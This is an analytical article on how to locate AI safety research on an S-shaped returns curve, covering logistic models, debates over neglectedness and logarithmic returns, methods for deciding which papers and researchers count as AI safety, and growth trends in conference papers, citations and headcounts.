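# Indicators for locating AI safety research on an S-shaped returns curve

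## What an S-shaped returns curve is, and what locating a field on it means

AI safety is research to prevent unintended or dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Its core part, alignment, is the attempt to make these systems pursue the goals people intend. A returns curve plots what a field has achieved against the total labour and money people have put into it. On an S-shaped curve, further effort achieves little at first, then much more, then less and less. Locating AI safety on this curve means finding out which of these stages it is in now, and so roughly how much an additional researcher or dollar would add.

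### Effort, achievement and slope

Effort can mean money or labour. Labour is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Both money and labour are counted cumulatively, so a field whose headcount has stopped growing still moves to the right along its curve as its staff keep working. Counting cumulatively also matters when comparing fields. In *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benjamin Todd notes that AI safety has become less neglected each year but is very new compared with work on climate change or biological risks, which have large cumulative resources behind them.

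Achievement is harder to measure because AI safety has no agreed unit of progress. The example below therefore uses an arbitrary scale on which 100 stands for everything the field could ever achieve.

The slope of the curve is the marginal return, which is what one more unit of effort adds. The slope defines three phases. It is low and only beginning to rise in the pre-threshold phase, rises steeply in the accelerating phase, and falls in the saturating phase. The accelerating phase ends at the inflection point, where the slope stops rising. The boundary between the pre-threshold and accelerating phases is less sharp, so any cut-off between them is a convention.

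The standard formula for an S shape is the logistic curve:

V(x) = L / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/w))

Here V is achievement, x is effort, L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, where the inflection lies. The width w sets the steepness: the smaller it is, the more abrupt the rise. The slope works out as

V′(x) = (V/w) × (1 − V/L)

which gives some idea of why a field might behave like this. Early on, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope is proportional to V, as if each result made the next one easier. Near the ceiling the bracket shrinks towards zero, because little remains to find.

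Suppose a field has L = 100, m = 1,000 and w = 200, so that V(x) = 100/(1 + exp(−(x − 1000)/200)). Here x is the number of researchers, and each does the same fixed amount of work.

| Researchers so far | Achieved, out of 100 | Added by one more researcher | Added by one more, 100 researchers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.7 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| 1,600 | 95.3 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

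The 401st researcher and the 1,601st add the same amount, about 0.023. So someone who measured a low marginal return, even perfectly, would still not know whether the field had barely started or was nearly finished. They could tell by checking how the return changes as the field grows. After another hundred researchers, the slope has risen by half if the field started at the 401st, and fallen by more than a third if it started at the 1,601st. The second column would also distinguish the two cases, but only for someone who knew the ceiling, which nobody does for AI safety.

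### Size over time and returns to effort

The returns curve is different from a graph of a field's size over time, though people often confuse the two. Size over time can also be S-shaped, and researchers who fit logistic curves to yearly paper counts are usually describing growth in size. A field can be at completely different stages on the two curves.

If every doubling of total effort in a field adds ten points of achievement, the field has logarithmic returns, a standard form of diminishing returns. Suppose total effort doubles every three years, from 100 units to 3,200 over fifteen years. On a chart of its size, the field grows exponentially and seems to be taking off, yet it gains only ten points in each three-year period. The first ten points took 100 units of added effort and the last ten took 1,600, so the return per unit fell sixteenfold.

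Mathematics may have followed this pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post, observes in a footnote that the number of mathematicians had grown roughly exponentially while they proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, and concludes that returns to effort in mathematics were roughly logarithmic.

A field kept small by lack of money has a flat growth chart, but its next hundred researchers might still achieve more than its last hundred did.

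### Why the question arose

The debate began in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Neglect counts in a problem's favour because of diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours has compared this to picking fruit from a tree, where people take the low fruit first and then have to climb higher for each later meal. Its *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* adds that the 100th person on a problem is likely to make a much larger difference than the 10,000th, and that returns diminish approximately logarithmically. The heuristic still supports the case for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts risks from advanced AI at the top of its list and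 says that probably only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The marginal return in a field falls as the total effort in it grows.
2. Field A has absorbed less effort than field B, and the two are otherwise alike.
3. Therefore one more researcher achieves more in A than in B.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute the first premise, which is false to the left of the inflection point on an S-shaped curve. In the worked example, a field with 400 researchers is more neglected than one with 1,000, but its next researcher adds less than a fifth as much.

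In early 2020 two people made this criticism about causes in general, rather than AI safety in particular. One, who writes as saulius, had looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents sold as snake food, and had at first thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on either. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius argues that a new cause takes extra work at the start. The first workers must build knowledge from nothing, as beginners without mentors, and persuade supporters to care about a problem they have never heard of. The post calls this only a minor argument against new causes, and one that the information gained can outweigh. It adds that a new problem may still be promising even if a first attempt finds no immediate way to help.

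The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued for the S shape on different grounds. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he recalled that when he told people war between great powers deserved attention, they asked what anyone could do about it. He took their puzzlement as evidence that "It's actually an S curve." People who had never discussed AI would be equally puzzled about what to do about it, he said, so returns increase while people in a field are still finding out where they can contribute. In his view, the community had already done the work of building the infrastructure for AI, which was a reason to follow through.

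That places AI work beyond its slowest stretch by 2020. A commenter under saulius's post disagreed, saying AI research was still at the "far left end of the graph" because nobody was yet building anything that resembled dangerous AI, so papers could only inform more papers. Neither offered a measurement. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens the commenter's premise but doesn't settle the disagreement about position. Having real systems to study could raise the slope of the curve without showing how far along it the field has come.

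Donny Feng, in a later post on the same forum, explains when each assumption should hold. Returns tend to diminish where contributions are modular, additive and independent, as when a charity hands out bed nets. They can increase where a contribution becomes more useful as others join in, where work needs a large investment before it produces results, or where people get better with practice. Feng holds that most real cases pass through lag, growth and maturity, and puts solar power at the start of its growth phase. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, while solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity. Solar power is a good example partly because its share of electricity can be compared with a ceiling of 100%. AI safety has no such percentage, so the method does not carry over to it.

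### The reply that returns are roughly logarithmic

Defenders of the heuristic can point out that its formal version does not need the first premise. That version multiplies three ratios: the good done per percentage of the problem solved, the percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. The intermediate terms cancel, so the product is the marginal return whatever the shape of the curve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* reports that 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which made the middle ratio quantitative.

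This is right, and saulius conceded it in the comments, but objected that people use the framework casually and that it is confusing to apply to fairly new causes. The problem is that the middle ratio depends on the shape of the curve. With logarithmic returns the ratio is constant, so neglectedness works as the heuristic assumes. On the example curve, a 1% increase in effort adds 0.09 points at 400 researchers and 1.25 points at 1,000, so anyone estimating the ratio must already know which phase the field is in.

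Eli Lifland and commenters discussed whether returns to AI safety are logarithmic under Lifland's 2022 post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. One reader guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, was very cost-effective and that later spending would yield 10 to 100 times less. Lifland doubted this for AI because the field seemed "pre-paradigmatic", without a settled framework, so there might be no easy early gains. Lifland's best guess was "diminishing log returns the whole way down", or perhaps slightly increasing returns within the first $100 million or 100 people. Another commenter, who had assumed logarithmic returns in cost-effectiveness analyses, found them reasonable, but for AI safety only up to about $3 billion.

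If the guess about the first 100 people is correct, AI safety, with about 1,000 people, passed its rising stretch long ago. Someone who puts the midpoint of the S curve at several thousand researchers would say that stretch has hardly begun. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of m, and the comments contain no data on it.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, however, gives a theoretical argument for the logarithmic view. It considers a field of many separate problems whose difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. There are then about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of work as there are that take 100 to 1,000. Solving each batch brings a similar total benefit, but the second takes about ten times as much work, so every doubling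 of total effort yields roughly the same benefit. The result does not depend on researchers choosing problems well. Even when they spread their effort equally over all the problems at once, returns diminish, though a little more slowly. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, whereas a strictly logarithmic curve would have halved it.

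The abstract of *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) lists drug approvals and historical research progress among the evidence for this pattern. But *Areas of endeavour* warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. That is a large exception here, because it is disputed whether AI safety is still at its beginning. The model also assumes that the problems are already known and separate. This fails if researchers must first find out what the problems are, or if solving one makes many others easier.

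A comment under the *Most problems* post calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a default for someone who knows nothing about the structure of a problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have given no appreciable chance of supplying billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Anyone who knew what vaccines involve could have seen that in advance.

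Studies of research in general do not settle the matter either. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviewed eight of them and found mostly increasing returns for countries and mixed results for universities. The studies compare institutions of different sizes and count papers, citations and patents, which may not track knowledge.

In principle, the two hypotheses are easy to tell apart. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount. On the example S-shaped curve, doubling from 400 to 800 researchers adds 22 points, from 800 to 1,600 adds 68, and from 1,600 to 3,200 adds fewer than 5.

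### What turns on the answer

For one person choosing a career, a field's phase may matter less than it seems, because the 401st and the 1,601st researcher directly add the same amount. It matters more to a funder who can bring in 600 researchers, because they would add 45 points to a field of 400 but only 4.5 to a field of 1,600. Two fields with the same marginal returns can therefore differ tenfold in how much a large donor can add to them.

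The phase also affects how to divide resources. Where returns diminish, it makes sense to spread money over several fields and move on from each as its returns fall. Where returns increase, two half-funded efforts may both stall in the flat early part of the curve, so MacAskill concluded that people should spread out less. Small donors would have to coordinate, since the value of each contribution depends on whether others contribute too. Poor early results would be a reason to leave a saturating field, but to be patient with one that hasn't reached the threshold.

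### Candidate indicators

Nobody can read the slope for AI safety off a chart, so the evidence has to come from indicators, measurable quantities whose values are more likely in one phase than in another. Several follow from the mechanisms above. If set-up costs hold a field back, for instance, its newcomers should struggle for want of mentors, and its members should disagree about what to work on. All of them are open to outside causes, such as a surge of money or public interest, which can move an indicator while the field stays where it was on its curve. The candidates are:

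- growth in the numbers of papers, citations and researchers;
- the shape of the co-authorship network, a graph that links researchers who have written papers together, and whether it is one connected community or many separate groups;
- the citation network, in which arrows run from each paper to the papers it cites, as a sign of whether new work builds on earlier results;
- the time newcomers take to become independent researchers, who choose and lead projects without a supervisor;
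- the extent to which researchers agree on what the open problems are;
- research productivity, the rate of improvement in some outcome divided by the effort spent on it, which comes closest to measuring the slope itself;
- the same measurements for each subagenda, a line of work with its own methods and questions, since one may be saturating while another has barely started.

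## Deciding which papers and people count as AI safety

Each of these indicators needs a starting list of papers or people, and the existing lists vary greatly in size. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. A 2026 classification of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, found 2,328 over eight years. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) ended up with 383 in *AI Safety for Everyone*. The compilers searched different sources and also defined AI safety differently.

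Research on making AI systems reliable is a large field with decades of engineering behind it, while work on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals is a small and recent one. An analyst who counts the whole reliability field as AI safety could place it in a different phase from an analyst who counts only the work on wrong goals, without either making a mistake. Analysts have to set the boundary before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick, perhaps without noticing, the one that gives the phase they expect. There are four common ways to draw the boundary.

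### Keyword search

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". This gave 2,666 papers. They added 117 by snowballing, or following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. Then they screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383 of the 2,783, about one in seven.

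Most results of a raw keyword search are irrelevant. "Align" also matches papers on aligning images or DNA sequences, and CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* reports similar trouble with "safety" and "security". Even after screening, the largest group among the 383 papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary reliability problem.

The search also misses papers that contain none of the three stems, which may include a study of how a neural network stores facts. Adding more terms helps only up to a point, because some terms are also common in other areas of machine learning. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, left "distributional shift" off their list for this reason, although it names a recognised safety problem. The two databases also leave out most preprints and all forum posts.

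### Citation clusters

Toner and Acharya used keywords only to find candidate clusters in CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers according to who cites whom. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI, and found 42. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read random samples of abstracts and dropped clusters where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

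Counting every paper in a cluster includes relevant papers that never use the keywords, but also irrelevant ones. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of papers relevant in a cluster on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, but 68% in one on robots that learn from people. Weighted by cluster size, their estimates imply that about 2,500 to 2,800 of the 15,197 papers are irrelevant. The range is partly due to one cluster's relevance figure, which is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

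The eight clusters also leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that restated worries about AI risk as technical problems for machine-learning researchers. The map placed it in a cluster with futurism and the philosophy of intelligence. A major update of the map in August 2021 replaced all eight clusters before the study came out, so a repeat count would not cover the same papers.

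Drawing the boundary from citations creates a worse problem for locating a field on its returns curve. This method selects papers that cite one another, so nobody can use the resulting set to test whether papers in the field do.

### Trained classifiers

ETO trained a classifier on labeled examples to identify AI safety papers for its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends. It defined AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real use, a definition it calls "broad by design." According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords, and used these to label articles automatically, including 15,000 that nobody had read. They trained a statistical model on these rough labels.

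ETO measured the model's precision, the share of the papers it selects that are AI safety papers, at 73.1%. It measured recall, the share of all AI safety papers that the model selects, at 79.8%. If those rates hold for the 45,000 articles, about 12,000 should not be there and about 8,000 others are missing. These errors nearly cancel in the total, which would be about 41,000 after correction, but not in a list of authors or a citation network.

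The true precision may be lower, because ETO gathered its test articles partly from conferences and workshops related to safety. Safety work is rarer among AI articles in general, so a larger share of the papers selected from them will be wrongly included. Some of the errors reflect disagreements about the definition. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. A few of the rules may have used publication year to classify articles, which is a problem in data meant to measure growth.

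### Language models

A language model can apply a written definition directly. For the 2026 conference classification, DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 accepted papers and put each in one of four classes: AI safety, in the sense of misalignment and risks from the most advanced models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. For other topics, ETO has a model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. This method required far fewer hand-labelled papers than training a classifier.

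A model that reads only abstracts will include some non-safety papers that mention safety as a selling point, and miss some safety papers whose relevance appears only in the full text. The classification also depends on how the classes are worded. In the conference data, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) counts as AI safety but explainability does not, although researchers sometimes use the words interchangeably. The compilers published their prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, but reported no precision or recall.

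Even a good model can classify only the papers it is given. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, from 2026, describes how a former quantitative trader started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude pick out about 3,000. A commenter's question about *Distill*, an online journal known for interpretability research, revealed that the database contained nothing from it.

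### Three datasets compared

The Almanac and the conference classification are the main current sources. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) presents an older collection that is now mostly of historical interest, but it covers the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers post work that often never becomes a paper.

| | Research Almanac | Conference classification | Kirchner and colleagues |
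|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | English-language articles and preprints | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Mainly Alignment Forum posts and arXiv preprints |
| Years | 2019–2024 | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | To 2022 |
| Definition | Broad | Narrow | Alignment |
| Method | Trained classifier | Language model | Selection by hand, then a classifier |
| Size | About 56,000 | 2,328 | 2,138 posts and 707 preprints, before correction |
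| Main gaps | Forum posts, Chinese-language work, the latest papers | Preprints, workshop papers, reports, posts | Most other venues, all later work |

The Almanac's total in the table follows from the 11,829 articles with American authors, which ETO gives as 21% of the whole.

The Almanac is larger than the other two and also defines AI safety differently. ETO's definition includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but normally excludes research agendas. Policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, and much early alignment work mainly reframed problems. The definition affects who counts as a major contributor. The ten companies with the most AI safety articles in the Almanac include the car-parts maker Robert Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose researchers appear on 74 and 51 of the conference papers, respectively.

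The conference data have a different gap. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about control, the design of safeguards that hold even if an AI system tries to get round them. Only 5 are about model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the language model gave each paper only one label and may have labelled some control papers as monitoring. Much of this work appears outside conferences. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers preprints and forum posts, and notes that OpenAI now puts a large part of its public safety work into system cards, the long reports that accompany its models. Since new lines of work tend to reach conferences last, conference data are likely to make the field look more settled than it is.

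### The false decline in preprints

In the first count by Kirchner and colleagues, the number of alignment preprints on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019 while Alignment Forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the drop, which could be read as a sign of saturation, came from their data collection. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, leaving out doubtful cases.

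That bibliography, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), also showed a drop in technical papers from safety organisations, from 73 for 2019 to 50 for 2020, while blog posts and other web items rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel found papers by asking organisations for lists and by going through review articles, and both methods pick up recent work late. They thought this delay might have a large effect, but it could not explain why papers on strategy and governance had not fallen as well, and they left the drop unexplained.

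To correct their data, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the alignment preprints they already had from other papers that those preprints cited. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it over arXiv's whole AI section and kept everything that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of preprints no longer declined but rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

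This is good evidence that the decline was an artefact, but weaker evidence about the size of the rise. The added papers outnumber the hand-picked ones by more than six to one, and the classifier was only moderately accurate. The AI section was growing, so even a constant rate of false positives would have produced a rising line.

### Which people count

Headcounts have the same problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. Most of that work happens in the teams that prepare companies' products. Including or excluding those teams could change the total by half.

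One option is to decide by employer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) partly did this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection. But only about 600 of the 2,328 conference papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so this rule would leave out most of their authors.

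Riedel and Deibel selected papers by motive, excluding those that would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. A researcher objected in the comments that they had listed one paper on robustness but left out another from the same year, by the same first author, that had four times as many citations. The main difference was that the listed paper had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel and Deibel conceded that judging motive can favour organisations known for safety. It also makes growth harder to measure, because if a safety problem becomes popular with mainstream researchers, papers on it no longer need a safety motive, and the field seems to shrink while its ideas are spreading.

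A simpler rule is to count only people with at least two papers in the chosen set. At ETO's precision, a person with one selected paper has a 27% chance of being included by mistake. With two papers, the chance would be about 7% if the errors were independent, but they aren't quite, because people write repeatedly on the same topic. However, the rule removes newcomers, and the speed at which they develop is one of the indicators.

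### A procedure

1. Write down a narrow and a broad definition, and make sure that everything in the narrow set is also in the broad one. The narrow one could follow Arb Research, which covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. The broad one could add everything that meets ETO's definition.
2. Choose the sources, including preprints and forum posts, and use the same ones for every year. Merge different versions of the same work.
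3. Apply one method to all years, without changing the model or the prompt partway.
4. Have two people check random samples of both the selected and the rejected papers, and report precision and recall.
5. Compute every indicator under both definitions.

Suppose a language model selects 1,000 papers out of 10,000. The checkers read 200 of those and find that 150 belong, so precision is 75% and the selection contains about 750 safety papers. They also read 300 of the 9,000 rejected papers and find that 6 belong, or 2%, which suggests the model missed about 180 safety papers. Recall is then 750/(750 + 180), or about 81%, and the best estimate of the field's size is 930 papers.

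The recall figure is uncertain because it rests on six papers. With a sample of this size, the true share of safety papers among the rejected ones could easily be between 0.7% and 4.3%, which would put recall between 66% and 92%. Reading more of the rejected papers, especially borderline ones, narrows the range faster than reading more of the selected ones. If borderline papers make up a larger share of the sample than of the pool, their weight in the estimate has to be reduced to correct for this.

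The checkers should repeat this separately for early and late years, because an error rate distorts the measured growth rate only if it changes over time. If recall rises from 50% to 80% while researchers publish the same number of papers each year, the count grows by 60% even though the field has not grown. The false decline in preprints occurred because recall fell.

The choice of definition matters little for an indicator that points to the same phase under both. When the phases differ, the analyst should report both values and examine the papers that cause the difference. AI ethics papers are one group to check separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95% of a combined set of 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields. A broad definition that includes both fields could therefore make AI safety look divided even if safety researchers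 are closely connected among themselves.

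## Measuring growth in papers, citations and researchers

Yearly numbers of papers, citations and researchers are the easiest indicators to compute. They measure effort and attention, so they show how fast AI safety is moving along the horizontal axis of its returns curve, but they are only indirect evidence of how steep the curve is at that point. If people tend to join fields where work is producing results, growth in these numbers should speed up in the accelerating phase and slow down in the saturating phase.

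### Papers at the main conferences

The 2026 conference classification applied one model and one definition to every year, which makes its counts comparable over time.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 55% |
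| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 266% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 101% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not comparable |

Safety papers increased 83-fold between 2019 and 2025. Some of this came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Safety papers as a share of all accepted papers, a measure that adjusts for this growth, rose 18-fold.

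The 2026 count doesn't yet include NeurIPS, so the 34% growth from 2025 compares two conferences with three. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 5,286 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. If NeurIPS 2026 accepts as many and 8.3% of them are about safety, it will add about 440 papers. The 2026 total would then be about 1,440, and growth would be about 94%, nearly the same rate as the year before.

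Silva also counted safety papers at ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. There were 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). This is only a partial check on the first count, because the ten conferences include the three in that count and both classifications used DeepSeek models. However, Silva relabelled a sample with a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics papers, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main goal.

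Silva's figures for AI ethics show why shares are more informative than counts. Ethics papers at the ten conferences nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences also grew. Safety papers increased in both number and share.

### Slower growth under a broad definition

The Research Almanac, which uses a much broader definition, shows slower growth. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. A year later, ETO reported growth of 312% for 2018 to 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. Both figures equal about 33% a year. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both analyses, because AI research as a whole was growing too.

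In the current Almanac's country table, ETO reports that safety articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all AI articles with American authors. The corresponding figures were 365% and 119% for China, and 1,481% and 212% for India. Safety also grew faster than AI as a whole in the six other countries that appear in both tables, so safety's share of AI articles is rising under the broad definition as well.

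The American figures imply that safety's share of American AI articles grew by only about a quarter in five years, while the share at the three conferences grew more than twelvefold. The broad definition adds topics that were already substantial areas of research in 2019, and their steadier growth hides the rapid growth of the narrower field.

Safety now makes up about 3% of AI research by the Almanac's totals. Part of the rise from 2% may come from changes in the data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the update uses an improved collection of articles with a new classification of research fields.

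### What a citation average can show

Safety articles receive more citations on average than other AI articles. For 2018 to 2023, ETO found an average of 28 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article. In its earlier analysis, the averages were 33 and 16. The high average for safety articles is not reliable evidence that safety research is useful. The drop from 33 to 28 is also not reliable evidence that newer work matters less, which would suggest saturation.

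One reason is the age of the articles. Suppose every article in a field gains eight citations each year after publication. If the field published the same number of articles in each of six years, the average at the end would be 20. If its output doubled every year, the average would be about 7, because most of the articles would be new. Growth in output alone can therefore lower a field's average. Output jumped in 2023, so the later of ETO's two samples probably contains a larger proportion of recent articles than the earlier one.

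Geography matters too. American articles receive more citations than Chinese or Indian ones, in safety and in AI generally, and Americans write a larger share of the safety articles. The effect can be estimated from the Almanac's figures for these three countries:

| | Safety: articles | Safety: citations each | All AI: articles | All AI: citations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 261,681 | 33.9 |
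| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 459,932 | 22.3 |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 186,797 | 11.4 |

Across the three countries, safety articles average 40.1 citations and AI articles average 23.4, a gap of 16.7. If safety articles came from the three countries in the same proportions as AI articles, their average would be 34.5 and the gap 11.1. So about a third of the gap comes from where the authors work. This result is approximate because articles with authors in two of the countries count twice. The same effect could explain part of the drop from 33 to 28, because the share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% between ETO's two analyses.

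The average is also a poor guide to how often a typical article is cited. In the current data, 1,643 of the 11,829 American safety articles (14%) are among the most-cited tenth of safety articles for their year. They average 235 citations each and account for 68% of the citations to American safety articles. The remaining articles average about 18.

A better measure would count the citations each paper receives in its first two years and compare the median with that of other AI papers from the same year and country. Even so, citation averages are weak evidence about AI safety's phase because they measure attention, which a field can attract in any phase. A few founding papers can collect many citations before anyone has made progress on the problems they describe, and a saturating field has many authors to cite old results.

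### Counting researchers

The number of researchers is a closer proxy than the number of papers for effort, which is on the horizontal axis. The most detailed public count is a 2025 headcount of AI safety organisations, which estimated about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same compiler estimated 300 and 100 respectively.

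The compiler searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and checked their websites. The compiler then recorded each organisation's founding year and guessed its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list had 70 organisations and the non-technical list had 45. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well. The post gives the non-technical organisations a growth rate of about 30% a year, but on a straight line the percentage rate falls over time, because each year adds the same number of people to a larger total.

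Readers pointed to possible overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 and with 40 FTEs, and a corrected version reduced the technical total from 620 to 604. A member of a research centre listed at 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. The compiler agreed with an academic researcher's objection that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety and misses those who do safety research elsewhere, particularly at universities.

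The most serious problem for measuring growth is that the compiler gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers that year. The data show about 50 technical FTEs in 2015, but someone who was in the field then guessed that there were at most 30, and the compiler accepted that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Growth from 50 to 600 in ten years is 28% a year, while growth from 30 to 600 is 35%.

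It also means that the curve shows when today's organisations were founded, weighted by their current size, and not how they grew or shrank over time. This matters for an exchange under the post, in which a reader said that the curve looked more like an S than an exponential because it flattened in 2025. The compiler answered that the data ended in September 2025 and so missed organisations founded later that year.

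That is a fair answer for 2025, but the list shows a slowdown before then. Technical organisations founded in 2023 account for 136 FTEs, those founded in 2024 for 83, and those founded in 2025 for 24. The method would produce a slowdown like this even if the field were growing at a constant rate. New organisations are usually small, and the data will count their later hires under their founding year. They are also harder to find. The most recent years are therefore the least complete, as with the false decline in preprints.

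Revisions to the estimates show the same problem. The compiler estimated fewer than 50 technical FTEs for 2016 in the 2022 data, but more than 100 in the 2025 data. A reader inferred that the compiler keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, and that the current total might be 50–100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. However, the compiler had also changed the model. The old one assumed that every organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily, which gives lower numbers for early years, so some of the revision comes from the change of model.

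Despite these problems, the headcount allows a rough estimate of total effort. If the number of FTEs has grown exponentially at an annual rate g, the total work done so far is about the present number divided by ln(1 + g). With 600 FTEs, that gives about 3,100 researcher-years at 21% growth and 2,000 at 35%. Total effort would double every 3.6 years at the lower rate and every 2.3 years at the higher.

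The number of conference papers has grown much faster than this. Part of the difference is that a headcount based on organisations covers a shrinking share of the people who publish on AI safety. The conference data link 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of the 954 papers retrieved from 2026.

### Testing the shape of growth

Exponential and S-shaped growth are hard to tell apart by eye because the two curves look almost the same at first. Two simple tests can help, but both concern the field's size over time, and an inflection point in size doesn't imply one in returns.

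The first test uses the percentage growth rate. If N is the size of a field, r its initial growth rate and K its ceiling, then under logistic growth

(rate of growth in N) / N = r × (1 − N/K)

If growth is logistic, a plot of the percentage growth rate against size is a straight line that slopes down to zero at the ceiling. Exponential growth gives a flat line. For yearly data, the analyst should plot each year's percentage growth against the size at the end of that year, because logistic growth then gives an exactly straight line.

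From 2021 to 2024, the growth rate of safety papers rose with the annual number of papers, from 19% to 266%, which fits neither pattern. It then fell to 101% in 2025. A line through the points for 2024 (266% at 370 papers) and 2025 (101% at 744 papers) reaches zero growth at about 973 papers. An analyst using only the counts for 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that the field had passed its inflection point and that these conferences would never publish more than about 973 safety papers a year. In 2026, two of the three conferences published 999 between them.

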